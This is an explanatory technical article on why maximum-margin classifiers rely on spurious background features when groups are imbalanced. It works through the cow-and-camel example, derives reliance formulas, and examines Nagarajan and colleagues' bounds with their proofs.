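# Why maximum-margin classifiers rely on spurious features when groups are imbalanced

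## Groups, spurious features and the maximum margin

A maximum-margin classifier separates two classes of examples with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest example on either side. The basic support vector machine, a standard machine learning method since the 1990s, is this classifier. With a wide margin, new examples that differ slightly from the training examples still fall on the correct side. But part of the margin's width may come from an irrelevant feature, such as the background of a photograph. When the backgrounds change, the classifier makes mistakes, mostly on combinations of class and background that were rare in training.

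Researchers call the link between such a feature and the class a spurious correlation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) treats a correlation as spurious if there is no reason to expect it to hold in the same form in later data. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists other names for the same problem, including shortcuts, dataset bias and group robustness. It also describes neural networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease.

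### Cows, camels and their backgrounds

The usual teaching example is a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues. In the training photographs, most cows are on green pasture and most camels are in desert. A neural network trained on these photographs learns a simple rule that labels green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

Nobody trained that network, but the idea has a basis in a smaller observation. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image-recognition service on a few photographs of cows. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows on an alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for cows on a beach. Later papers sometimes credit the cow-and-camel task to this study, although it included no camels. The study's main experiment, which provides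 stronger evidence, used images from automatic wildlife cameras. A classifier for 15 kinds of animal had an error of about 19% at camera locations seen in training and 41% at new ones. A new location changes the lighting as well as the scenery, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the background.

In the cow and camel example, each photograph has a label y, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The animal's shape is the invariant feature, x_inv, because its relation to the label is the same in training and at test. Some papers call this the "core" or "stable" feature. The background is the spurious feature, x_sp, which is correlated with the label in training but may not be at test. It is +B for grass and −B for sand, where B is a positive number that sets the size of the background feature.

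The label and background together define four groups. The background matches the label in the majority groups and conflicts with it in the minority groups.

| Photograph | Label y | Background x_sp | Group | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +1 | +B | majority | 45 |
| Camel on sand | −1 | −B | majority | 45 |
| Cow on sand | +1 | −B | minority | 5 |
| Camel on grass | −1 | +B | minority | 5 |

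The harshest test reverses the correlation completely, so that every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses this test, and the counts in the table come from Nagarajan's talk of the same title. A classifier that uses only the background gets 90 of the 100 training photographs right, but none of the photographs in the reversed test set.

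Average accuracy hides this sort of failure. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) note that a classifier with a test error of 1% could be wrong about every member of a small group. They therefore measure worst-group error, which is the highest test error among the four groups. On test photographs with the same mix as the table, the background-only classifier has an average error of 10% and a worst-group error of 100%.

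Real networks show a milder version of the same gap. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset by placing cut-out photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water and land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A ResNet50, a standard image network, learned to classify every training image correctly, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. The network was overparameterised, meaning that it had enough parameters to fit every training example whatever features it relied on, and the way it fit the rare ones did not generalise to new images.

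### The widest gap

A linear classifier is much simpler than a ResNet50, simple enough to solve by hand. It computes a score

score(x) = w_inv · x_inv + w_sp · x_sp + b

and predicts "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. The numbers w_inv and w_sp are weights, and b is an intercept that shifts the boundary. If the shape of the animal takes many numbers to describe, x_inv and w_inv become lists of numbers and the formula stays as it is. Write w for all the weights together and ‖w‖ for their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

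The margin of an example is its label times its score, and a positive margin means a correct prediction. The background adds R = B · w_sp to the margin of a majority example and subtracts R from the margin of a minority example. R is the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature. Moving a cow from grass to sand, with nothing else changed, lowers its margin by 2R. If 2R is larger than the cow's original margin, the classifier labels it a camel.

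A dataset as a whole also has a margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The distance of a correctly classified example from the boundary is its own margin divided by ‖w‖. Now multiply all the weights and the intercept by ten: every score grows tenfold, but the boundary, where the score is zero, stays put. That leaves the scale free, and the convenient choice is the one at which the nearest example has a margin of exactly 1. Its distance from the boundary is then 1/‖w‖, and making the distance as large as possible is the same as making the norm as small as possible. Hence the standard form of the problem:

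minimise ‖w‖² subject to y · score(x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

This problem has a solution whenever the data are linearly separable, meaning that some flat boundary puts every training example on its correct side. The examples that determine the boundary are called support vectors, and they have a margin of exactly 1. Deleting any other example leaves the boundary unchanged.

The maximum-margin boundary can also be described without weights, using convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all; on paper, it is the region a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose. Bennett and Bredensteiner (2000), in *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers*, show that finding the maximum margin is equivalent to finding the two closest points of the two classes' hulls. The boundary crosses the segment between those points at its midpoint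 and at a right angle (Crisp and Burges, *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers*). If c₊ is the closest point in the cow hull and c₋ the closest in the camel hull, the weights are w = 2(c₊ − c₋)/‖c₊ − c₋‖².

### Where gradient descent ends up

Few people who train a classifier today try to maximise the margin. They use gradient descent to reduce a loss, usually the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−margin)) averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the logistic loss nevertheless converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier on any linearly separable dataset, from any starting point, if the step size is fixed and small enough.

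Only the direction of the weights converges. Once the weights separate the data, doubling them always lowers the loss further, so they grow without limit. Their direction, w/‖w‖, sets the tilt of the boundary and converges very slowly.

The theorem applies to plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods such as Adam can lead to a different solution. It also assumes a classifier with no separate intercept. If we add an intercept b as the weight of a constant input, gradient descent ends up minimising ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖², which can give a different boundary. When the data are symmetric between the two classes, b is zero under both objectives, so the boundary is the same.

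A second way to reach the same classifier is to add a penalty on ‖w‖² to the logistic loss and let the penalty shrink towards zero. The direction of the best weights again tends to the maximum-margin direction. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods to study linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the internal representations of a pretrained network. Probes are common in practice, so the linear theory is directly useful even if one distrusts any analogy between linear classifiers and whole deep networks.

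### Four points and a puzzle

Nagarajan and colleagues found two explanations in earlier work for why a maximum-margin classifier would use the background. The first is that the invariant feature is only partly predictive. If some of the animals are too blurred to tell apart, the background carries extra information that the classifier needs to be as accurate as possible. The second is that the spurious feature is simpler to learn. For example, a straight line might separate grass from sand, while telling the animals' shapes apart takes a complicated curve.

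Both are reasonable, but neither covers the case where shape always determines the label and a linear classifier can predict the label from shape alone. Classifiers seem to fail in that case too, so Nagarajan and colleagues reduced the problem to it. Let x_inv be exactly +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and let x_sp be +B or −B as before. Every photograph then lies at one of the four corners of a rectangle in the plane.

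The maximum-margin classifier for these points takes a few lines to find. Pick a cow on sand and a camel on sand. Their margins are

cow on sand: w_inv − R + b

camel on sand: w_inv + R − b

and each has to be at least 1. Add them, and the background and the intercept both cancel, which leaves 2 · w_inv ≥ 2. So w_inv is at least 1, and ‖w‖² = w_inv² + w_sp² is at least 1 as well. The only way to get it down to 1 is to set w_inv = 1 and w_sp = 0. With b = 0 this choice gives all four points a margin of exactly 1, so it meets every constraint and is the solution. Reliance is zero for every value of B.

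The same answer follows from the hulls. The cows' hull is the vertical segment at x_inv = 1 between −B and +B, and the camels' hull is the matching segment at x_inv = −1. The segments are parallel and 2 apart, so the maximum-margin boundary is the vertical line halfway between them and depends only on shape. The invariant-only boundary is the boundary of the best classifier that gives the spurious feature no weight, and here it is the same line.

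The argument does not depend on the 45-to-5 imbalance. More cows on grass only repeat a constraint that is already on the list, and duplicate points do not change the convex hull. Suppose B = 1 and the boundary favours the majority, with w_inv = 1 and w_sp = 0.5. The 90 majority photographs move from a distance of 1 to about 1.34, and the 10 minority photographs move from 1 to about 0.45. The average distance rises, but the dataset's margin is the distance to the nearest example, which falls by more than half.

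This also follows from the form of the maximum-margin weights, which are always a sum of support vectors, each multiplied by its label and a non-negative coefficient. After multiplication by the label, every majority example becomes (1, B) and every minority example becomes (1, −B). The only mixture of these that gives (1, 0) is half of each, so the majority's coefficients in the mixture add up to one half whether there are forty-five copies or forty-five million.

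A single minority photograph, of either animal, is enough to make reliance zero. If there are none, the weights are built from (1, B) alone and become (1, B)/(1 + B²), so reliance jumps from zero to B²/(1 + B²), which is one half when B = 1. Adding one cow on sand to a million ordinary photographs brings reliance back to zero, though real classifiers are unlikely to be so easy to fix.

Unequal counts alone do not explain reliance on the spurious feature. Yet Nagarajan and colleagues got a maximum-margin classifier to fail on data that look similar. They split images of handwritten digits into two classes, the first five digits and the rest, and passed the images through a large random transformation so that a flat boundary could separate the classes. Then they attached one extra number, +B or −B, as the "background". The digits alone determined the label, but the more strongly the extra number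 correlated with the label in training, the worse the classifier did when the correlation was reversed at test. In the four-point data, new majority examples only repeat existing points, whereas a new handwritten digit is a different point and may lie closer to the boundary than any earlier digit.

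## How unequal distances from the boundary tilt the classifier

In the four-point data, all the animals are the same distance from the invariant-only boundary, and the boundary with the widest gap has no tilt. Real photographs vary in how clearly they show the animal. If the few cows on sand in a training set all happen to be clear, while some of the many cows on grass are hard to make out, tilting the boundary widens the gap.

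Four points are still enough to show this. The first coordinate is shape (x_inv) and the second is background. The cow on grass is at (m_maj, +B) and the cow on sand is at (m_min, −B). The camels are their mirror images through the origin, with the camel on sand at (−m_maj, −B) and the camel on grass at (−m_min, +B). The invariant-only boundary is the vertical line x_inv = 0, so m_maj and m_min are the two groups' distances from it.

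The intercept b is zero here. Reversing the sign of every point and every label gives back the same dataset, so if a boundary with intercept b is the best one, the boundary with intercept −b must be equally good. But the maximum-margin boundary is unique, as Hajnal (2026) notes in *An Iterative Geometric Approach to Optimizing Separating Hyperplanes*, and that leaves only b = 0. Each camel then imposes the same constraint as the cow it mirrors, and two constraints remain:

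cow on grass: m_maj · w_inv + R ≥ 1

cow on sand: m_min · w_inv − R ≥ 1

As before, R = B · w_sp is the reliance on the background.

### One example, solved

Suppose m_maj = 1, m_min = 4 and B = 2. With no weight on the background, the cow on grass requires w_inv = 1. The cow on sand then has a margin of 4, which is 3 more than required. Each row of the following table fixes w_sp and gives the smallest w_inv that satisfies both constraints.

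| w_sp | Smallest w_inv | Margin, cow on grass | Margin, cow on sand | ‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

In the first step, the background weight w_sp adds 0.01 to the squared norm, while lowering the shape weight w_inv from 1 to 0.8 removes 0.36. For a small w_sp, the reduction is roughly proportional to w_sp and the increase is its square, so a little reliance on the background always lowers the norm if the minority has margin to spare. The spare margin runs out at w_sp = 0.3. Beyond that point, w_inv has to grow with w_sp to keep the cow on sand at the required margin.

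The maximum-margin weights are therefore (0.4, 0.3). Their norm is 0.5, compared with 1 for the invariant-only classifier. The distance from the boundary to the nearest photograph rises from 1 to 2, and the gap between the classes from 2 to 4. Both classifiers get every training photograph right, so training accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

A new cow on sand sits at (1, −2) if its shape is as hard to read as that of the training cow on grass. The classifier gives it a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and labels it a camel. The invariant-only classifier would have given it a score of 1.

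The same steps work for other distances. When both groups are support vectors, both constraints hold with equality. Adding them gives w_inv, and subtracting then gives R:

w_inv = 2/(m_maj + m_min)

R = (m_min − m_maj)/(m_maj + m_min)

Reliance is the difference between the distances divided by their sum, so it is zero when the distances are equal, as in the four-point data. The formula uses only the distance from the boundary to each group's nearest member, not the number of photographs in each group. Because of sampling, the nearest member of a large group tends to be closer to the boundary, but the geometry treats the two distances as given.

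### What a reversed background does

The failure at (1, −2) is an instance of a rule that holds for any dataset with a two-valued background. Reversing the background lowers a majority photograph's margin by 2R, so a majority support vector drops from a margin of 1 to

1 − 2R.

Nagarajan and colleagues use this calculation to interpret their bounds, noting that when R is near 1, a reversal lowers the margin from about 1 to about −1. The classifier misclassifies reversed majority support vectors once R exceeds 1/2. In the worked example, R is 0.6, so the margin after reversal is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, as found above.

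A new cow on sand gets a positive score only if its x_inv is greater than R/w_inv. This threshold is 1.5 in the example, and it equals (m_min − m_maj)/2 whenever both groups are support vectors. The training cow on sand, at 4, is well above it. A new cow on sand at 1.4 would be misclassified, even though its shape is clearer than that of the training cow on grass.

Doubling the margin makes the classifier worse at test. With a margin of 2, any training photograph can move by less than 2 in any direction without crossing the boundary, but reversing the background moves it by 2B, which is 4 here. With the invariant-only classifier, a photograph can move by less than 1 in shape, but by any amount in background, without crossing the boundary. Maximising the margin assumes that a unit of change is equally likely in shape and in background, which is wrong for this test.

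### When the minority stops mattering

Hajnal's paper describes an algorithm that also reaches the solution, by starting from any separating boundary and turning it towards the best boundary for the nearest points alone. The margin grows as the boundary turns, until another example gets in the way. In the worked example, the nearest points to the vertical boundary are the cow on grass and the camel on sand. The best boundary for those two alone is perpendicular to the line joining them and 63 degrees from vertical.

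After the boundary turns 20 degrees, the majority photographs are 1.62 away from it, up from 1, and the minority photographs are 3.07 away, down from 4. At 37 degrees, both groups are at a distance of 2. Turning further would bring the minority photographs closer than that, to 1.41 at 45 degrees, so the algorithm stops at the weights (0.4, 0.3).

If the minority photographs are far enough away, they never get in the way, and the boundary makes the full turn. To find out when this happens, leave the minority constraint out and solve for the majority alone. The shortest weights that satisfy m_maj · w_inv + B · w_sp = 1 point in the direction of the cow on grass itself:

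w = (m_maj, B)/(m_maj² + B²)

R = B²/(m_maj² + B²)

These weights are the right answer for the whole dataset if they also give the cow on sand a margin of at least 1. That requires m_min · m_maj − B² ≥ m_maj² + B², which rearranges to

m_min ≥ m_maj + 2B²/m_maj.

With m_maj = 1 and B = 2, the threshold is 9. The next table keeps those two values and moves the minority outwards.

| m_min | Reliance R | Majority support vector after reversal | Distance to nearest photograph |
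|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 2.24 |
| 20 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 2.24 |

From 9 onwards, deleting both minority photographs would not change the classifier, even though they are correctly labelled and correctly classified. In the four-point data, by contrast, one minority photograph was enough to reduce reliance to zero.

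Reliance is continuous across the two cases. For m_min ≥ m_maj, it is the smaller of (m_min − m_maj)/(m_maj + m_min) and B²/(m_maj² + B²). The second quantity is an upper limit set by the size of the background feature, B. If B is no larger than m_maj, this limit is at most 1/2, so reversing the background cannot push a majority support vector over the boundary, however far away the minority is. Such errors can occur only if the background is larger than the nearest majority shape (B > m_maj) and the minority is more than three times as far out as the majority.

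Making the background feature larger than that does not always increase reliance. With distances of 1 and 4, R rises with B until B is about 1.22 and then stays at 0.6. A larger B lets a smaller w_sp produce the same R, so the raw weight is a poor measure of how much a classifier depends on a feature. At B = 10, w_sp is only 0.06, but a reversal does the same damage as at B = 2.

Chaudhuri and colleagues studied the same limiting solution with clouds of points instead of single points. They call it the spurious classifier and define it as the ideal classifier for data with no minority. They prove that the maximum-margin classifier can converge to it as the majority grows, even when the minority is present. Their condition is that the majority's most extreme point lies farther from its group's centre than the minority's does from its own, by at least twice the background shift B plus some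 small terms. The four-point version has a different threshold because its points have no spread in other directions, but in both versions the minority ends up too far from the boundary to affect it.

### Reliance as a difference between two totals

The formulas for R in terms of m_maj and m_min need a single shape coordinate and mirrored classes. Another formula needs neither. It uses the coefficients of the support vectors in the maximum-margin weights, which are the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) derive the conditions they satisfy in *Mathematics of Data Science*. Writing α_i for the multiplier of example i,

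w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, with α_i ≥ 0 and Σ α_i y_i = 0,

and α_i is zero for every example whose margin is greater than 1.

Now read off the background coordinate, where y_i x_i is +B for the majority and −B for the minority. If A_maj is the sum of the multipliers on majority support vectors and A_min the sum on minority ones, then

w_sp = B · (A_maj − A_min).

This holds exactly for any separable dataset with a two-valued background, no matter how many numbers describe the shape. The spurious weight is positive if the majority's total is larger, zero if the totals are equal, and negative if the minority's total is larger.

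In the worked example, the shape coordinate gives A_maj + 4 · A_min = 0.4 and the background coordinate gives 2 · (A_maj − A_min) = 0.3, so A_maj = 0.2 and A_min = 0.05. Each total covers a cow and the camel that mirrors it. With an even split, the cow on grass has a multiplier of 0.1 and the cow on sand has one of 0.025. Both totals are positive, so neither constraint can be dropped, which confirms that the weights (0.4, 0.3) are optimal.

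The closest points of the two convex hulls, which Bennett and Bredensteiner linked to the maximum margin, provide a second check. The cows' hull is the segment from (1, 2) to (4, −2). One of its points nearest to the camels' hull is (1.6, 1.2), which is four fifths cow on grass and one fifth cow on sand, the same four-to-one ratio as 0.2 to 0.05. The mirror point for the camels is (−1.6, −1.2), and the two points are 4 apart, as expected.

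A multiplier is also the rate at which the minimum of ‖w‖²/2 grows as its constraint becomes stricter. If we require a margin of 1.1 from the majority photographs instead of 1, the minimum rises from 0.125 to 0.146. Making the same change for the minority photographs instead raises it only to about 0.130. The increase is about four times as large for the majority because its shapes are close to the boundary and contribute little margin per unit of weight. Putting some weight on the background meets the majority's constraint with a smaller ‖w‖²/2 than using shape alone.

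Group size does not directly affect these totals. Suppose there are 90 copies of majority photographs and 10 of minority ones, as in the original cow-and-camel counts, and each group's total is shared equally among its photographs. Each majority photograph then has a multiplier of about 0.0022, and each minority photograph has one more than twice as large, 0.005, but the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature depends on the totals.

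As the minority moves outwards, the total of its multipliers shrinks, reaching zero at the threshold m_maj + 2B²/m_maj. At this threshold, the minority photographs lie on the edge of the gap with a margin of 1, so they are support vectors by the usual definition even though their multipliers are zero. Hajnal calls such points redundant.

### Which group is closer to the boundary?

Descriptions of minority examples in this literature can seem to contradict each other because they refer to different boundaries. In their slides, Nagarajan and colleagues label the minority's invariant margin "large" and the majority's "tiny". In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write that a model relying on the shortcut has smaller margins on the minority than on the majority. Both statements hold in the worked example, as the distances for its cows show.

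| Cow | Distance from the invariant-only boundary | Distance from the maximum-margin boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Training, on grass, at (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Training, on sand, at (4, −2) | 4 | 2 |
| New, on sand, at (1, −2) | 1 | −0.4 (wrong side) |
| New, on grass, at (4, 2) | 4 | 4.4 |

The classifier's reliance on the spurious feature depends on how far the training photographs are from the invariant-only boundary. The classifier treats grass as evidence for a cow only if the nearest minority photograph is farther from that boundary than the nearest majority photograph. If it is nearer, the spurious weight changes sign. For example, if the two distances are swapped, so that the cow on grass is at 4 and the cow on sand is at 1, the solution becomes (0.4, −0.3). Grass then counts as evidence for a camel, although most cows in the training set could still be standing on grass. A new cow on grass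 at a distance of 1 gets a score of −0.2.

A correlation between background and label does not by itself determine the direction of the tilt. Nagarajan and colleagues allow for both signs in the proof of their upper bound. The shapes in whichever group the background term hurts must compensate by supplying a margin of at least 1 + |R|. In the original example that group is the minority, and its shape contributes 4 · 0.4 = 1.6, which is exactly 1 + 0.6.

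Training photographs from the two groups are equally far from the learned boundary when both are support vectors. The difference in distance reappears with new photographs, where any cow on sand is closer to the learned boundary than the same cow on grass would be, by 2R/‖w‖ (2.4 in the example). If new cows on sand include unclear ones, as cows on grass do, some of them will be misclassified. The example assumes that they do, because the cows on sand in the training set were unusually clear and being on sand doesn't make a new cow clear.

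Puli and colleagues observed the same contrast in a simulation. Each of their examples has one feature equal to the label, a background feature of size 10 that matches the label 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples fitted all of them. On new data, it was about 90% accurate on majority examples and about 30% accurate on minority ones. The margin of a new minority example here is w_inv − R plus a noise term that averages zero, so the classifier gets more than half of these examples wrong if R is larger than w_inv, as it is in the worked example, where R = 0.6 and w_inv = 0.4.

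Distance from the boundary is hard to measure directly in a deep network, but one can alter the images and see which predictions change. Kumar (2026) did this in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, with a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Blurring the training images changed the prediction for about 70% of the minority images, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. On unblurred test images, accuracy was 57.3% and 77.8% in the two minority groups and 93.6% and 99.7% in the two majority groups.

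The blur was strong enough to remove fine detail but left colour and coarse structure in place, so it probably damaged the bird more than the background. The worked example is similar. If every shape value shrinks to a third and the backgrounds stay the same, the cow on grass still scores 0.73, while the cow on sand drops from 1 to −0.07. Kumar instead attributes the fragility to the network memorising minority images one by one, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from a single training run on one dataset.

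## Upper and lower bounds on the spurious weight

With a single shape coordinate, a maximum-margin classifier's reliance on the background follows from two distances, m_maj and m_min. An image has thousands of coordinates, and the photographs nearest to one boundary may be far from another, so there is no fixed pair of distances to put into the formula. Nagarajan and colleagues replaced the distances with norms in a theorem, published at ICLR in 2021, that bounds the reliance from below and above. The bounds depend mainly on how large the weights would have to be to fit the minority alone, and to fit the whole training set, without using the background.

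### Five assumptions

The theorem covers what Nagarajan and colleagues call easy-to-learn tasks. A task is a collection of data distributions, or domains. The training data come from one domain and the test data from another, such as a world in which every cow stands on sand. The task has to meet five conditions:

1. A linear classifier that uses only the invariant features makes no errors in any domain. In the cow example, shape alone always determines the label.
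2. The invariant features have the same distribution in every domain. The mix of clear and unclear animals does not change between training and test.
3. Among examples with the same label, the invariant and spurious features are independent. Cows on sand are a random sample of all cows.
4. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, +B and −B. At test it may take others.
5. The invariant and spurious features occupy separate coordinates. Rotating the whole space would make no difference, because the maximum-margin boundary rotates with the data.

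Each condition removes a different reason for using the background. If the first condition failed, the background could supply information that the shapes lack. Nagarajan and colleagues accept that the second may look unrealistic, because the kinds of cows and camels could vary between domains, but they point out that classifiers fail more easily without it.

The proof uses only the first, fourth and fifth conditions, which require that the invariant features can separate the training set and that the background adds exactly R to every majority margin and subtracts R from every minority margin. The second and third conditions matter for interpreting the result. They ensure that if the minority in a training set is unusually easy to classify, this is due to chance in sampling rather than a general property of cows on sand.

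The two-distance example, with m_maj = 1, m_min = 4 and B = 2, can arise when all five conditions hold. Suppose every animal is at a distance of 1 or 4 with equal probability, whatever its background. If the training set has one cow on sand and one camel on grass, both of these animals will be at 4 a quarter of the time. A large majority will almost certainly include cows and camels at 1. The majority photographs at 4 then lie beyond the margin, so they do not affect the solution.

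### The skew ratio

Let S be the training set, and S_maj and S_min its majority and minority groups. For any set T of training examples, let v(T) be the shortest vector of invariant weights that gives every example in T a margin of at least 1 when the background has zero weight and the intercept can take any value. The largest possible distance between an invariant-only boundary and the nearest example in T is then 1/‖v(T)‖.

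The skew ratio compares the norm needed for the minority with the norm needed for everything:

κ = ‖v(S_min)‖ / ‖v(S)‖.

The ratio κ cannot exceed 1, because weights that work for the whole training set also work for the minority. When κ is below 1, the data have a geometric skew, and a smaller κ means a stronger skew. In the two-distance example, the minority needs a weight of 1/4 and the whole set needs a weight of 1, so κ = 1/4.

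In the main text of their paper, Nagarajan and colleagues state an informal version of the theorem for B = 1, where w_sp and R are the same number:

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/κ − 1.

If κ is close to 0, the lower bound is close to 1, so reversing the background misclassifies the majority support vectors. If κ is close to 1, the upper bound is close to 0 and a reversal has little effect. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that κ falls as the correlation strengthens, because the minority group shrinks. But neither the correlation nor the group sizes appear in the bounds. They observed the link between group size and κ in image data and take it as given.

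The informal version also leaves out terms that are not always small. For four points with m_maj = 1, m_min = 1,000 and B = 1, κ is 0.001, so the informal lower bound is 0.94. But the true reliance is at its upper limit, B²/(m_maj² + B²) = 0.5. The full theorem avoids this error.

### The full theorem

The full version needs a second kind of norm. Let ṽ(T) be the shortest vector of invariant weights that gives every example in T a margin of at least 1 and every other training example a margin of at least 0. The requirement on the other examples can lengthen the vector but cannot shorten it. On features computed from handwritten digits and small colour photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm was about the same with and without this requirement.

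The theorem then uses six quantities.

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| κ | ‖v(S_min)‖ / ‖v(S)‖ |
| κ̃ | ‖ṽ(S_min)‖ / ‖v(S)‖ |
| κ₂ | ‖v(S_min)‖ / ‖v(S_maj)‖ |
| κ̃₂ | ‖ṽ(S_min)‖ / ‖ṽ(S_maj)‖ |
| c₁ | 1/(2B‖v(S)‖) |
| c₂ | 1/(2B‖ṽ(S_maj)‖) |

In the two-distance example, all six happen to equal 1/4.

The constant c₁ compares 1/‖v(S)‖, the distance from the invariant-only boundary to the nearest photograph, with 2B, the distance a photograph moves when its background is reversed. A large background feature therefore makes c₁ small. In the digit experiment, B was 100, about a tenth of the length of a typical vector of invariant features.

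For any maximum-margin classifier on an easy-to-learn task, the theorem as printed is

R ≥ max(1 − 2√(κ̃ + c₁²), 0) if κ̃₂ ≤ √(1/4 − c₂²),

|R| ≤ min(1/κ − 1, B‖v(S)‖) if κ₂ ≤ 1.

The lower bound requires the minority to be much easier to separate than the majority, while the upper bound requires only that the minority be no harder to separate.

### Proof of the lower bound

The proof constructs a classifier that uses the background and whose weight vector has a small norm. The maximum-margin classifier's norm can be no larger, which is only possible if it also uses the background.

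To build the classifier, take ṽ(S_min), double it along with its intercept, and put a weight of 1/B on the background. This classifier has a reliance of 1. A majority example gets at least 0 from its invariant features and 1 from its background, so its margin is at least 1. A minority example gets at least 2 from its invariant features and loses 1 to its background, so its margin is also at least 1. The built classifier therefore satisfies every constraint. The maximum-margin classifier w is the shortest that does, which gives

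‖w‖² ≤ 4‖ṽ(S_min)‖² + 1/B².

In the two-distance example, the constructed classifier has weights (0.5, 0.5) and a norm of 0.71, compared with 1 for the invariant-only classifier and 0.5 for the best one. The cow on grass has a margin of 1.5 and the cow on sand has a margin of 1.

The next step bounds ‖w‖ from below. The background contributes at most |R| to any example's margin, so the invariant features and the intercept have to supply at least 1 − |R| for every example. Suppose |R| is less than 1. Dividing the invariant weights and the intercept by 1 − |R| then gives an invariant-only classifier with margins of at least 1 everywhere, and no such classifier is shorter than v(S). Hence

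‖w‖ ≥ ‖w_inv‖ ≥ (1 − |R|) · ‖v(S)‖.

Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by ‖v(S)‖ gives

1 − |R| ≤ √(4κ̃² + 1/(B²‖v(S)‖²)) = 2√(κ̃² + c₁²),

which rearranges to

|R| ≥ 1 − 2√(κ̃² + c₁²).

If |R| is 1 or more, this holds automatically. The constant c₁ comes from the term 1/B², the squared background weight of the constructed classifier.

The skew ratio κ̃ is squared here but not in the printed theorem. The published proof includes the square in its working but drops it in the last line. Since κ̃ is at most 1, κ̃² is no larger than κ̃, so the printed bound is correct but weaker than what the proof shows.

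So far, the bound applies only to the size of R, which could still be negative. To rule this out, Nagarajan and colleagues repeat the second step for the majority alone. The background adds R to each majority margin, so the invariant features have to supply at least 1 − R. The same algebra, with ṽ(S_maj) in place of v(S), gives

1 − R ≤ 2√(κ̃₂² + c₂²).

If the right-hand side is at most 1, R cannot be negative. Solving this inequality for κ̃₂ gives the side condition κ̃₂ ≤ √(1/4 − c₂²), which is where c₂ comes from. In the example, κ̃₂ is 0.25 and the limit is 0.43, so the condition holds.

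This step has a small gap. Using ṽ(S_maj) assumes that the invariant weights also put the minority on the correct side, but they may not if R < −1. A different argument closes the gap and shows that the side condition is unnecessary whenever the proof's lower bound is positive.

Suppose R were zero or negative. The built classifier has a reliance of 1, so some weighted average of it and w would have a reliance of zero. An average of two classifiers that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them, and it is no longer than the longer of the two. This average would therefore be an invariant-only classifier no longer than the built one. But when the lower bound is positive, the built classifier is shorter than v(S), the shortest invariant-only classifier, so R must be positive.

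### Proof of the upper bound

The upper bound starts from the group that the background hurts, which is the minority if R is positive and the majority if R is negative. That group's invariant features have to supply at least 1 + |R|. Dividing by 1 + |R|, as before, shows that ‖w‖ is at least (1 + |R|) times the norm needed for that group alone. The side condition κ₂ ≤ 1 means that the minority needs the smaller norm of the two groups, so in either case

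‖w‖ ≥ (1 + |R|) · ‖v(S_min)‖.

The invariant-only classifier v(S) satisfies every constraint, so ‖w‖ ≤ ‖v(S)‖. Together these give 1 + |R| ≤ 1/κ, which is the first part of the upper bound. For the second part, the spurious weight is a component of w, so |w_sp| ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ ‖v(S)‖, and multiplying by B gives |R| ≤ B‖v(S)‖.

The side condition matters only when the reliance R is negative. If R is positive, the background hurts the minority, and R ≤ 1/κ − 1 holds without the side condition. So κ = 1 rules out positive reliance but still allows negative reliance. Swapping the distances in the example gives κ = 1 and R = −0.6, which the side condition excludes because κ₂ = 4.

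### How close are the bounds?

In the two-distance example, the true reliance R is 0.6. The proof's lower bound is 1 − 2√(1/16 + 1/16), or about 0.29. The printed version of that bound, 1 − 2√(1/4 + 1/16), is negative and therefore uninformative. The upper bound is the smaller of 3 and 2, so the bounds place R between 0.29 and 2. This range includes values above and below 0.5, so the bounds are too loose to determine whether a reversal misclassifies the majority support vectors.

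Nagarajan and colleagues remark that they did not intend the bounds to be numerically tight, and that they could have tightened the proof in numerous places but preferred to keep it simple. The upper bound is easy to improve here. The proof compares w with the invariant-only classifier, whose squared norm is 1, but the built classifier has a squared norm of only 0.5. The proof also ignores the spurious weight's own contribution to the norm. Correcting both gives

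(1 + R)²/16 + R²/4 ≤ 1/2,

which lowers the upper bound from 2 to 1.

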